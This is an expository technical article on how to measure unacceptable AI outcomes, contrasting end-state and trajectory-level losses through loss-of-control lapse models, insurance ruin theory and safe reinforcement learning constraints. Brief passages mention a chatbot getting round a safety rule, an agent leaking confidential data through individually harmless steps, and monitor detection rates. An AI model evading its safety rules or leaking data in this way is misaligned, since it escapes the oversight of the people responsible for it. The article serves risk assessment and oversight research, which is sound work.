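# Trajectory-Level and End-State Loss in Defining Unacceptable AI Outcomes

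## What it means to judge an outcome by its end or by its whole course

End-state loss and trajectory-level loss are two ways to quantify how badly things went when deciding whether a way of building, deploying or running artificial intelligence (AI) carries too much risk. An end-state loss depends only on the state of the world at the end of the period under study, while a trajectory-level loss can depend on everything that happened during that period. The two often agree, because bad events tend to leave the world worse off. They differ over failures that people later repair, such as a temporary loss of control over an AI system.

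Loss of control, in ordinary terms, means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims other than those its makers or users intended. A system can be misaligned without any loss of control, for example when operators notice the wrong aim and switch the system off. Loss of control comes in degrees. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting it from public sources, treats it as varying in severity and time, and counts even a chatbot that gets round one of its safety rules as technically a case.

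Suppose two histories cover the same ten years. In the first, people control their AI systems throughout. In the second, they lose control at the start of the fourth year and regain it a year later, and by the end of the tenth year the world is exactly as it is in the first history. An end-state loss depends only on the last state, so it assigns both histories the same value and can't count the year without control. A trajectory loss depends on the whole course, so it can assign the second history a higher value, though whoever defines it may decide that a year without control adds nothing if the damage is later repaired.

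The exact match at the end is artificial, since anyone who died during the lost year would still be dead in the tenth. An end-state loss would count those deaths and any other lasting effects, but not the lost year itself. Some writers think this is right. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that loss of control happens in society all the time and emphasizes whether a failure is recoverable. A reason for the opposite view comes from economics. Sen (1997) argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people's preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. Someone with such preferences could object to a year of decisions by machines even if every decision turned out well.

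### States, policies and limits

The formal vocabulary comes largely from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions earn reward. A **state** is a description of the situation at one moment, as detailed as the problem requires. For the two histories, one word per year is enough: "control" or "lapse", where a lapse is a period without control that ends when people regain it. A **trajectory** is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish. In the second history, the states are control for three years, lapse for one, and control for six. The **horizon** is the time up to which outcomes count. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) defines it as the number of time steps in an episode. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) uses a horizon of only 0.75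 seconds for a warehouse robot that has to stop before it hits something.

A **policy** is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "shut down any system that ignores two instructions in a row". The same policy can lead to many trajectories, each with its own **probability**, because the world does not respond the same way every time. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that once the policy is fixed, the actions no longer have to be specified separately, and only the probabilities of moving from one state to the next remain.

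A **loss** is a number that measures how bad an outcome is, and a **risk measure** turns the uncertain losses of a policy into one number to compare with a **limit**. Suppose a policy leads to no lapse in control with probability 0.9, and to a single one-year lapse that ends well before the ten-year horizon with probability 0.1. Let the loss be the number of years without control. The expected loss, which weights each loss by its probability, is 0.1. Expected shortfall, another common risk measure, averages the loss over only the worst cases. For the worst 5%, it equals 1, because all of them contain the lapse. With a limit of 0.5, the policy is acceptable by the first measure and unacceptable by the second. If the loss instead counts only whether control is absent at the end of the tenth year, every trajectory has a loss of 0, so both measures equal 0 and the policy is acceptable however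 strict the limit.

The choice of loss therefore comes before the choice of risk measure, and a cautious risk measure cannot make up for a loss that leaves out the relevant events. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by Nagaraj and Lee of the US Federal Reserve, treats a risk measure as a constraint, and the set of arrangements that satisfy it as an institution's statement of how much risk it will bear. Satisfying the constraint may not be enough to make a risk acceptable, though. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) asks that the risk of harm remaining after all safety measures be both limited and justified, and that people remain able to revise the assessment. On this view, the remaining risk is not acceptable merely because every available measure has been tried.

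In symbols, write s_0 for the first state and s_T for the state at the horizon T. An end-state loss is a function of the last state only:

L(s_T)

A trajectory loss is a function of the whole sequence:

L(s_0, s_1, ..., s_T)

Each state can include the action that led to it, so actions need no separate symbol. An end-state loss is a special case of a trajectory-level loss, since a function of the whole sequence can ignore every state except the last. But if a trajectory-level loss assigns different values to two histories that end in the same state s_T, no function of s_T can reproduce it. Adding a record of the past to s_T could remove this limit.

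Climate science makes the same distinction. In the *Glossary* of its sixth assessment report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) distinguishes between metrics that compare greenhouse gases by their climate outcome at a specified point in time and metrics that add up the outcome over a time horizon. Global warming potential, the metric countries use to report their total emissions, adds up the outcome. According to the IPCC, the choice of metric and horizon depends on the policy's purpose.

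Judging a whole course is also different from judging its steps one at a time. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by using tools, which reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the organisation. Each step looks harmless on its own, but together they leak data. In the paper's tests, a language model that checked single steps caught 53% of violations, while a monitor that tracked how the situation built up across steps caught 95%.

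### Three states and a recovery rate

A small model with three states (control, lapse and permanent loss) makes "temporary" and "permanent" precise. In each period, a world under control either stays there or enters a lapse. A world in a lapse returns to control with probability r, enters permanent loss with probability q, and otherwise stays in the lapse. Permanent loss is an **absorbing state**, meaning that a world that enters it stays there with probability 1. A lapse is reversible as long as r is above zero.

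Statisticians call this structure the illness–death model with recovery. *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events* uses home, hospital and death as the three states, and *A hybrid landmark Aalen-Johansen estimator for transition probabilities* uses employment, sick leave and permanent disability. Both versions also allow a direct move from the first state to the third, which one could add here to represent a loss of control that is final from the start.

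Medical data show how much an end point can leave out. Dudel and Myrskylä (2020), in *Estimating the number and length of episodes in disability*, reanalysed a Copenhagen trial from the 1960s in which 251 patients with liver cirrhosis received the steroid prednisone and 237 received a placebo. Over a ten-year window, both groups could expect to live 5.9 years, so judged by survival alone, the drug made no difference. But the treated patients spent 3.7 of those years with normal liver function, against 3.1 for the others. They relapsed less often but did not recover more often, so in the terms of the control model, the drug lowered the chance of a lapse and left r unchanged.

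Let D be the average length of a lapse when q is zero. Every lapse lasts at least one period, and with probability 1 − r it then continues as if it had just begun. So D = 1 + (1 − r)D, which gives D = 1/r. A lapse lasts two periods on average when r = 0.5 and 100 when r = 0.01. When r = 0, it never ends, which makes it an absorbing state. If permanent loss is also possible, the average falls to 1/(r + q), and the lapse ends in recovery with probability r/(r + q). A shorter average is not necessarily an improvement. With r and q both at 0.01, lapses last 50 periods on average instead of 100, but half of them end in permanent loss.

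The probability that a lapse is still going after n periods, again with q at zero, is (1 − r)^n:

| Recovery rate r | Average length of lapse | Still in lapse after 10 periods | After 100 periods | After 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 periods | 0.1% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 periods | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 periods | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 periods | 99% | 90% | 37% |
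| 0 | without end | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Let r be the chance of recovering from a lapse in any one period. Over a horizon of 10 periods, r = 0.01 is hard to distinguish from r = 0, because about nine in ten lapses outlast the horizon in the first case and all of them do in the second. Over 1,000 periods the difference is clear, since almost every lapse ends when r = 0.01 and none does when r = 0. The difference between "irreversible" and "slow to reverse" is therefore one of degree, and where an assessor draws the line depends on how far ahead they look.

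The IPCC calls a disturbed state irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that time scale, so it can describe one kind of ice-sheet retreat as irreversible on a scale of decades to centuries. A literature review, *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found that researchers use the word both in this relative sense and categorically, for a final end. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for learning agents that work without resets, uses a categorical definition, in which an agent is in an absorbing state when no sequence of permitted actions leads back to where it could have started. Even this definition depends on which actions are permitted. For example, a robot on its back is permanently stuck if nobody may touch it. The recovery rate r likewise depends partly on policy, since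 backups and rehearsed shutdown procedures can raise it.

The choice between end-state and trajectory-level loss matters much less for absorbing states, which a world cannot leave once it enters them. A world in an absorbing state at the horizon is exactly one that has entered it by then, so an end-state loss misses only the date of entry. The two losses differ over lapses, from which the world can recover before the horizon. Karim and colleagues treat the two cases separately. The core of their risk score uses the probability that a system is in a catastrophic absorbing state at the horizon, and they define severity as the final consequence of a failure to avoid counting the same damage at every step. A separate penalty, weighted by the user, adds up the expected time the system spends degraded and poorly observed.

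Absorbing states create a difficulty when the horizon is infinite. If the chance of falling into one never drops below some fixed amount ε per period, the chance of escaping for n periods is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. As *REVERSAL-BENCH* points out, absorption is then certain in the long run. If ε is one in a thousand, the upper bound on the chance of still being safe is 37% after 1,000 periods and about one in 22,000 after 10,000. All policies with such a minimum risk per period have the same eventual risk, 100%, so eventual risk can't be used to choose between them. Absorption is not certain if the danger declines fast enough. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and halves every period, the chance of never falling in is about 98%.

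Dhodapkar and Pishori sensibly treat a safety violation by an AI agent as absorbing, meaning the agent can never leave that state, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone. In their model, every agent left unsupervised eventually commits a violation. That certainty comes more from the model's design than from the data, since only two of 67 recorded runs on debugging tasks ended in a violation. They therefore looked at short horizons, where the differences between tasks reappear. An agent on a communication task that had reached even a mild level of risk had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, while on debugging and system administration tasks the chance stayed below 5% from any starting point.

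### Where a driverless car's losses become irreversible

In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) study a feature that steers a driverless car sharply around an obstacle, in a controlled skid if necessary, when braking might not be enough. They call a state hazardous if it has some chance of turning into a loss state, and they define risk as the probability of that happening within a limited time. When the risk crosses a threshold and the possible loss is irreversible, the car must take evasive action.

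The formal split assigns every loss state to one of two sets that do not overlap. A loss is reversible if the system can return to a non-loss state within a *finite* time, without permanent damage or long-term consequences, and irreversible if the system cannot return within a *short* time. A slow recovery can meet both definitions. For example, a loss with a recovery rate of 0.01 per week lasts about two years on average, which is finite but hardly short for a car. If it leaves no lasting damage, it belongs in both sets.

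The line between reversible and irreversible loss is also unclear in the worked example. Of its seven levels of loss, the five milder ones, from customer dissatisfaction up to serious damage to the vehicle and harm to the environment, count as reversible, while injury and death count as irreversible. Yet the description of environmental loss mentions long-term detrimental effects, which the formal definition excludes from the reversible set, and an earlier remark in the same paper lists property damage as irreversible. Many injuries also heal. The split looks more like a ranking by severity than a sorting by recovery time. Severity may well be the right basis for deciding when to swerve, but the definition depends on recovery time.

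The same paper has a small example of the two histories. When a truck pulls out and the car avoids it, the drive goes from normal driving to a detected hazard, to an imminent collision, to a successful manoeuvre and back to normal driving, the same state as if no truck had pulled out. Arab and colleagues simulated 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision at a blocked junction. The car could avoid the truck comfortably in 44.5% of them, and only by aggressive manoeuvring in a further 36.1%. A loss that counts only collisions is zero for both groups. A loss over the whole drive can penalise the second group for the seconds in which the car was close to hitting the truck.

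## Five loss measures applied to the same three policies

A trajectory-level loss can record only whether control was ever lost, add up the time without control, or ignore lapses that end quickly enough. Insurance mathematicians worked out formulas for most of these options because they face a similar question about whether an insurer that runs out of money for a month and then recovers counts as ruined.

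The periods run from 1 to the horizon T. Let x_t be 1 if control is absent in period t and 0 if it is present. Let D be the number of periods without control, x_1 + x_2 + ... + x_T, and let M be the length of the longest unbroken run of such periods. P stands for probability and E for expected value.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| End-state | P(x_T = 1) | Probability that control is absent at the horizon |
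| Ever-lost | P(D > 0) | Probability that control is lost at any time |
| Grace-period | P(M > g) | Probability that control is lost for more than g periods in a row |
| Duration | E[D] | Expected number of periods without control |
| Random-grace | E[1 − exp(−qD)] | Probability that the time without control outlasts an allowance of random length |

### How insurers define ruin

In the standard model, an insurer's surplus X_t is its starting capital plus the premiums it has collected by time t, minus the claims it has paid. Classical ruin happens the first time the surplus falls below zero, or below another threshold such as the minimum capital that a regulator requires. Guérin and Renaud (2015), in *On the distribution of cumulative Parisian ruin*, write the time of ruin as

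τ = inf{t > 0 : X_t < 0}

where "inf" picks out the earliest such time. The risk measure is the probability that τ comes before the horizon. With "control is absent" in place of "the surplus is below zero", this is the ever-lost measure, and a later recovery makes no difference to it. European regulation sets a limit on this kind of risk. According to Peralta and Vallejo (2025), in *Hybrid Risk Processes*, the Solvency II rules require an insurer's probability of ruin to stay within 0.5% a year.

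Classical ruin is a harsh standard for a company that can borrow, or that has other business to support a loss-making line until it recovers. Dassios and Wu therefore proposed a milder one in 2008, as Nguyen and Borovkov (2021), in *Parisian ruin with random deficit-dependent delays for spectrally negative Lévy processes*, recount. Under Parisian ruin, an insurer fails only if its surplus stays below zero for an unbroken stretch of a given length, which leaves it time to put its finances in order. The name comes from Parisian options, financial contracts whose payoff depends on how long a price stays above or below a barrier. In Guérin and Renaud's notation, with a grace period of length r, the time of Parisian ruin is

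τ_r = inf{t > 0 : t − g_t > r}

where g_t is the last time up to t at which the surplus was not negative. The difference t − g_t is the age of the current spell below zero, and it returns to zero at every recovery. This is the grace-period measure.

Guérin and Renaud introduced cumulative Parisian ruin, which occurs once the surplus's total time below zero, summed over all spells, exceeds the allowance. For control of AI systems, the corresponding probability is P(D > r). If the allowance is three periods, a history with three separate lapses of two periods each leads to cumulative Parisian ruin, because the lapses total six periods. It does not lead to Parisian ruin, because no single lapse exceeds the allowance. The cumulative measure suits a system that slips out of control often and briefly, if the harm builds up from one lapse to the next.

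A history can exceed an allowance only if it falls below zero at least once. Cumulative Parisian ruin is therefore never more probable than classical ruin, and Guérin and Renaud call it the less conservative measure. They also proved that the two times of ruin converge as the allowance shrinks to zero.

### Three policies over ten periods

Three invented policies show how far the measures can disagree. Each policy can lead to an uninterrupted history of control, to one lapse or to permanent loss, with these probabilities:

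| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a lapse | 30% | 1% | 5% |
| Length of the lapse | 2 periods | 2 periods | 8 periods |
| Chance of permanent loss | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |

The horizon is 10 periods. Every lapse begins in period 2, so even the long ones end before period 10. Permanent loss covers the last five periods, 6 through 10. No history contains both a lapse and a permanent loss.

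The end-state measure is then the chance of permanent loss, and the ever-lost measure adds the chance of a lapse. A grace period of three periods excludes the two-period lapses but not the eight-period ones. Policy A's expected duration is 0.3 × 2 + 0.001 × 5 = 0.605 periods.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Ever-lost | 30.1% | 2% | 5.1% |
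| Grace period of 3 periods | 0.1% | 1% | 5.1% |
| Expected duration | 0.605 periods | 0.07 periods | 0.405 periods |

Policy B is the worst by the end-state measure and the best by the ever-lost and duration measures. The grace-period measure puts A first and C last. A regulator who sets a limit on one of the three probabilities gets these sets of acceptable policies:

| Measure | Limit of 2% | Limit of 0.5% |
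|---|---|---|
| End-state | A, B and C | A and C |
| Ever-lost | B only | None |
| Grace period of 3 periods | A and B | A only |

The duration measure needs a limit in periods, so it is missing from this table.

Someone who worries mainly about permanent loss has a strong objection to the ever-lost measure, which counts a two-period lapse the same as an endless one. At a limit of 2%, it allows only the policy with ten times the others' chance of permanent loss. The end-state measure is open to the opposite objection, because it gives A and C the same value even though C carries a 5% chance that people will be without control for eight periods out of ten. Adding a grace period separates A from C, but it treats C's long lapses as if they were permanent.

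The risk depends heavily on the exact terms of the grace period. *Discrete time ruin probability with Parisian delay* (2014), which works in whole periods as the example does, counts a lapse that lasts at least d periods, while Guérin and Renaud count one that lasts longer than r. If d and r are both two periods, policy A's risk is 30.1% under the first definition and 0.1% under the second.

 For these three policies, the rule in *Discrete time ruin probability with Parisian delay* would turn the grace-period measure back into the ever-lost measure.

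A long grace period can make the measure miss permanent losses that begin near the horizon. With an allowance of five periods, policies A and B both have a risk of zero, because a permanent loss that begins after period 5 has lasted only five periods by period 10. The measure would still count C's lapses. An assessor can avoid this problem by counting permanent loss separately or by extending the horizon. The frequency of checks also affects the result, since a lapse that begins and ends between two checks is not recorded. *Approximation of ruin probability and ruin time in discrete Brownian risk models* (2020) shows that the spacing of the observation times affects the approximate probability of both kinds of Parisian ruin.

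### Constraints in safe reinforcement learning

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning train an agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of harm within a limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common forms of that limit. The most popular is a limit ξ on expected cumulative cost:

E[c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + ...] ≤ ξ

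Here c_t is the cost at step t, between 0 and 1, and γ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. If the cost is 1 whenever the agent is in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, the sum counts visits to unsafe states. Wachi and colleagues list this as a separate type, called the state constraint. If the unsafe state is "control is absent" and costs are not discounted, the sum is the duration measure. A joint chance constraint limits the probability that the agent is ever in an unsafe state, which is the ever-lost measure.

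A fourth type limits the expected cost at every step, with a limit ξ_t that can change from step to step. The end-state measure is the special case where the limit is 1 at every step except the last. Since no cost exceeds 1, only the last limit can rule anything out.

The remaining three types require a limit to hold with probability 1. The limit can apply to the total cost, or to the cost of each step, where it is either fixed or varies over time. Under this standard, policies A, B and C would all fail a requirement that control never be lost, but all would pass a requirement that control be lost for no more than eight of the ten periods in total.

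Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, include a type that lies between an average and a certainty:

P(c_0 + c_1 + c_2 + ... > η) ≤ ε

This limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold η. If each period without control has a cost of 1, this is a limit on cumulative Parisian ruin. They illustrate cumulative limits with an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The battery does not refill between stretches of driving, so the total matters rather than the longest stretch.

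Wachi and colleagues also ask when one type of limit can replace another. They call one problem a conservative approximation of another if every policy that meets its limit also meets the other's. A limit on expected duration is a conservative approximation of a limit on the ever-lost measure, because

P(D > 0) ≤ P(x_1 = 1) + P(x_2 = 1) + ... + P(x_T = 1) = E[D]

By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Keeping the expected duration below 0.02 periods therefore also keeps the chance of ever losing control below 2%.

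The converse does not hold, because Policy B has an ever-lost probability of exactly 2% but an expected duration of 0.07 periods, 3.5 times the duration limit that would guarantee a probability of at most 2%. Dividing expected duration by ever-lost probability gives the average length of a loss of control when one occurs, which is 3.5 periods for B and about 7.9 for C. The longer the typical loss, the more acceptable policies a duration limit will reject if its only purpose is to prevent any loss at all.

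In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use the same inequality to train robots that must avoid collisions for a whole episode. They stress that the two kinds of limit are not equivalent and work out how discounting affects the guarantee. Suppose an undiscounted limit guarantees at most a 2% chance of ever being unsafe over ten periods. By their formula, a discount factor of 0.9 weakens that guarantee to about 3.4%. Over 1,000 periods, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. Mestres and colleagues still discount in their own experiments because it worked better in practice, and they give a stricter version of the cost that restores the original guarantee.

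Wachi and colleagues also show that limits on the expected loss at each step can reproduce a limit on the expected total. Their proof replaces the total budget with the budget remaining at each step, so the limit at each step depends on how much the policy has already used. Tracking the remaining budget amounts to adding memory to the state. Fixed limits would not be enough. Suppose the budget is 0.1 expected periods without control, and one policy uses all of it in period 2 while another uses all of it in period 7. Fixed limits that admit both policies must allow 0.1 in each of those periods, so they also admit a third policy that uses 0.1 in both, which is twice the budget.

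*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a remaining budget in this way to decide, before each action, how much cost is still tolerable, because a policy can meet its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a limit on expected cost does not cap the cost of each individual trajectory, and that researchers can only estimate the expectation from a finite number of runs. This makes rare permanent losses easy to miss. In 100 independent runs of policy A, there is a 90% chance of no permanent loss, so the estimated end-state risk would most likely be zero.

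A policy can also meet a limit on an average by choosing at random. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small decision problem in which the best policy within the limit picks between two actions with equal probability, and a method that tracks the accumulated cost of each path can't find that policy. Policy B fails a 0.5% limit on the end-state measure, but a developer who adopts B with probability 0.4 and A with probability 0.6 has an end-state risk of 0.46%, which is within the limit. The formula doesn't settle whether society should accept a random choice between policies when one of them is unacceptable.

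An expected duration can also be far from what usually happens. Guérin and Renaud cite Lévy's arcsine law for a surplus that starts at zero and moves randomly with no upward or downward trend. The surplus spends half of the time below zero on average, but the law's formula gives only a 13% chance that it spends between 40% and 60% of the time there, and a 41% chance that it spends less than 10% or more than 90%. Two policies with the same expected duration can therefore expose people to very different risks of a long loss of control, which is a reason to report P(D > r) beside the average.

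### Longer horizons and discounting

The ranking by duration depends on the horizon. The lapses in the example stay the same length however far ahead one looks, while a permanent loss keeps adding periods:

| Horizon | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 periods | 0.605 | 0.07 | 0.405 |
| 50 periods | 0.645 | 0.47 | 0.445 |
| 100 periods | 0.695 | 0.97 | 0.495 |
| 1,000 periods | 1.595 | 9.97 | 1.395 |

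Policy B goes from best to worst. It falls behind C at a horizon of about 47 periods and behind A at about 69.

For any horizon T of at least ten periods, the expected duration is pT + b, where p is the probability of permanent loss and b is a constant that depends on the lapses and on when permanent loss begins. For policy A it is 0.001T + 0.595, for B it is 0.01T − 0.03, and for C it is 0.001T + 0.395. Dividing by T gives the average share of time without control, which approaches p as the horizon grows. In the long run, the duration measure ranks policies by their probability of permanent loss, as the end-state measure does, because any difference in p eventually outweighs any fixed difference in lapses.

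Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe the same split for rewards. They call the long-run average the gain and the constant part the bias. The bias matters when two policies have the same gain, as A and C do. The end-state measure can't separate them, but the duration measure favours C by 0.2 periods at every horizon. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it remains the best for every discount factor close enough to 1. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) observes that such policies also reduce temporary costs to some degree.

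The agreement with the end-state ranking holds only because each policy's lapse can happen just once. Suppose A's 30% chance of a two-period lapse and B's 1% chance both recurred every ten periods, while the risk of permanent loss did not recur. A would spend about 6% of all time without control, against about 1.2% for B, and would not become the better policy by duration however long the horizon. The end-state measure would show almost none of this difference if the horizon fell between lapses.

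Discounting can prevent the reversal as well. If each period counts for γ times as much as the one before, a permanent loss is worth

1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ)

periods at the moment it begins. With γ = 0.9 this is 10 periods, even if the loss lasts for ever. An eight-period lapse is worth 5.7 periods on the same scale, so permanent loss counts as less than twice as bad. Discounted back to the first period, the expected durations over an infinite horizon are about 0.52 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.26 for C. Policy B, with its 1% chance of permanent loss, stays the best for ever.

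Dewanto and Gallagher explain that discounting costs by a factor γ is mathematically the same as leaving them undiscounted and giving the process a 1 − γ chance of ending after each period. A factor of 0.9 thus corresponds to a world that lasts ten periods on average. That may be reasonable for a machine that someone will eventually switch off. For a decision about permanent loss of control, it leaves out most of the future in which the loss would be felt, unless there is an independent reason to expect the world to end that soon.

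The ranking changes when the discount factor is closer to 1. Policy C overtakes B at about 0.9765, and A overtakes B at about 0.9853. These factors correspond to average lifetimes of 43 and 68 periods, close to the fixed horizons at which the undiscounted ranking changes. *ProSh* reports that practitioners often use a higher discount factor for safety costs than for rewards because meeting the safety limit matters most. In the example, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 would not change which policy is best.

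### A grace period of random length

A fixed grace period has a sharp edge. With an allowance of three periods, a lapse of three periods counts for nothing and a lapse of four counts as much as permanent loss. The random-grace measure smooths the edge by letting the allowance run out at a random moment, at a constant rate q. (This q is separate from the chance of permanent loss in the three-state model.) The average allowance is 1/q periods, and the probability that it has run out after a total of d periods without control is

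1 − exp(−qd)

Guérin and Renaud derive the overall risk by averaging this over all histories, which gives the formula in the first table, 1 − E[exp(−qD)].

Suppose permanent loss lasts forever, so it always exhausts the allowance and counts in full. With q = 0.1, a two-period lapse counts as 0.18 of a permanent loss and an eight-period lapse as 0.55. Policy A's risk is then 0.3 × 0.18 + 0.001, or about 5.5%. With q = 0.01, a two-period lapse counts as 0.02 of a permanent loss.

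| Rate q | Average allowance | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | Almost none | 30.1% | 2% | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 10 periods | 5.5% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.01 | 100 periods | 0.69% | 1.02% | 0.48% |
| Close to 0 | Almost unlimited | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |

When q is very large, the measure becomes the ever-lost measure, because any lapse uses up the allowance at once. When q is close to zero, it counts only permanent loss, so it agrees with the end-state measure. Policy B is the best of the three when q is above about 0.026 and the worst when q is below about 0.016. At q = 0.1, only B meets a limit of 2%, and no policy meets a limit of 0.5%. At q = 0.01, all three meet the 2% limit, but only C meets the 0.5% limit.

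It makes no difference here whether each spell gets its own clock, as in Parisian ruin, or one clock covers them all, as in cumulative Parisian ruin. Guérin and Renaud proved for a broad class of insurance models that a new random allowance for every spell gives the same probability of ruin as a single allowance for all of them. This is because the chance per unit of time that an allowance runs out is constant, so if it has not run out when the surplus recovers, what remains has the same distribution as a new allowance.

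Peralta and Vallejo point out another equivalence that gives q a practical meaning. If inspectors arrive at random times, at an average rate of q per period, and the insurer fails when one of them finds it in deficit, the probability of failure is the same as with a random allowance. For AI systems, one could replace the inspectors with emergencies that people can handle only if they are in control. The measure is then the probability that such an emergency arrives during a loss of control, and q = 0.1 means one emergency every ten periods on average. An assessor could try to estimate that rate from data, whereas the length of a fixed grace period is harder to justify with evidence.

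The random-grace measure is also closely related to discounting. Measured from its start, a single lapse of d periods has a discounted duration of (1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), which is proportional to 1 − exp(−qd) if γ = exp(−q). A discount factor of 0.9 matches a q of about 0.105, which is why both measures put policy B first. Unlike the random-grace measure, discounting also gives less weight to a loss that begins late. A permanent loss that starts in period 500 counts in full under the random-grace measure but for practically nothing at a discount factor of 0.9.

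### Severity and escalation

The example treats all periods without control as equally bad, so a chatbot that ignores its safety rules for two periods would count the same under all five measures as a system that takes over a power grid for two periods. Some insurance models include severity. In Nguyen and Borovkov's model, the length of the grace period depends on how large the deficit is when a spell begins, and a large enough deficit can mean immediate ruin. In the Omega model, which Peralta and Vallejo extend, the rate of failure can rise as the deficit deepens.

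Policy C has a lower random-grace risk than A at any rate q that applies to both, but this ranking can reverse if C's lapses are more severe. For example, if A's lapses are mild, with a rate of 0.01, and C's are severe, with a rate of 0.1, A's risk is 0.69% and C's is 2.9%.

The example also assumes that lapses don't affect the chance of permanent loss, whereas in the three-state model a world can pass from a lapse into permanent loss. If each period of a lapse carries a 1% chance of this, on top of the permanent losses already counted, the end-state measure rises from 0.1% to 0.70% for A, from 1% to 1.02% for B and from 0.1% to 0.49% for C. With a limit of 0.5%, policy A is no longer acceptable, although the measure still gives no weight to lapses themselves.

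These figures are almost identical to the random-grace results for q = 0.01 because the arithmetic is nearly the same. An assessor who cares only about the end state, but believes that lapses become permanent at a rate q, should therefore rank the policies much as the random-grace measure does. The dispute between end-state and trajectory-level losses is thus partly a factual dispute about how often lapses become permanent.

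Lapses could also make permanent loss less likely, if people respond to them. *On the time spent in the red* (Renaud, 2013) models an insurer that raises its premiums as soon as its surplus enters a danger zone and lowers them after the surplus recovers. The higher premiums speed up the recovery. If operators tightened their controls after a short lapse and kept them tight, policy A's frequent lapses might reduce its risk of permanent loss below 0.1%.

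## Whether a loss over a trajectory can be rewritten as a loss at the end

Mathematically, a trajectory-level loss can be rewritten as an end-state loss by adding the relevant history to the description of the last state. If that description records how long control was absent, a loss that depends only on the last state can depend on that duration too. However, the record may belong to the assessor's notes about the past rather than to the world at the horizon.

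### Adding a record to the state

The simplest record is a running total. It starts at z_0 = 0 and adds up x_t, which, as before, is 1 in periods without control. After each period,

z_t = z_(t−1) + x_t

At the horizon, z_T is the number of periods without control. The enlarged state is the pair (s_t, z_t), so this number is a function of the final enlarged state, (s_T, z_T). Replacing x_t with the cost c(s, a) of taking action a in state s makes z_T the total cost instead.

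The ever-lost measure needs only a one-bit flag, f_t = max(f_(t−1), x_t), which rises to 1 at the first loss of control and never falls. A measure with a grace period needs a counter for the length of the current spell without control, k_t = x_t × (k_(t−1) + 1), which returns to zero whenever people regain control. Because the counter may be back at zero by the horizon even after a spell that was too long, the state must also store the longest spell so far, or a flag for whether the counter ever exceeded the allowance.

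For the histories behind policies A, B and C, the records at the end of period 10 are:

| History | Control at the end | Total | Flag | Current spell | Longest spell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss of control | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-period lapse | Yes | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Eight-period lapse | Yes | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Permanent loss from period 6 | No | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The top three rows have the same end state if the records are left out. Including the records makes all four end states different, so a loss on the enlarged end state can reproduce any of the five measures.

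Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, turned this trick into a general method. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it within the last few steps. They write such rewards in a logic whose statements refer only to the past and present, and their algorithm labels each state with the part of the history that affects the reward. This works because one can update many statements about the past one step at a time. "Control has been lost at some point" is true now if control is absent now or if the statement was true a period ago, which is the rule for the flag. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, also use a coffee example and observe that the reward depends on history if the state records only current requests and deliveries. Adding a list of unserved requests to the state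 would remove this dependence.

The record can be much smaller than the full history. Three states and two actions allow up to 6^10, or about 60 million, histories of ten periods, but only 33 combinations of a state and a whole-number total from 0 to 10. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if only the total matters, the rest of the history can be dropped, because any policy that uses the full history can be replaced by one that uses only the current state and the running total and gives the same probabilities for the state and the total. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) likewise notes that storing whole histories can make the number of states grow exponentially, and finds that one extra number per objective is enough when combining objectives with different discount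 rates.

Some records don't fit in a finite memory. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes rewards that depend on the current step and the state of a finite-state machine, which can distinguish only finitely many kinds of history. The ever-lost flag needs two states, and a grace period of three periods needs five (a current spell of 0, 1, 2 or 3, and "exceeded"). A running total with no horizon can grow without limit, so no finite-state machine can store it exactly.

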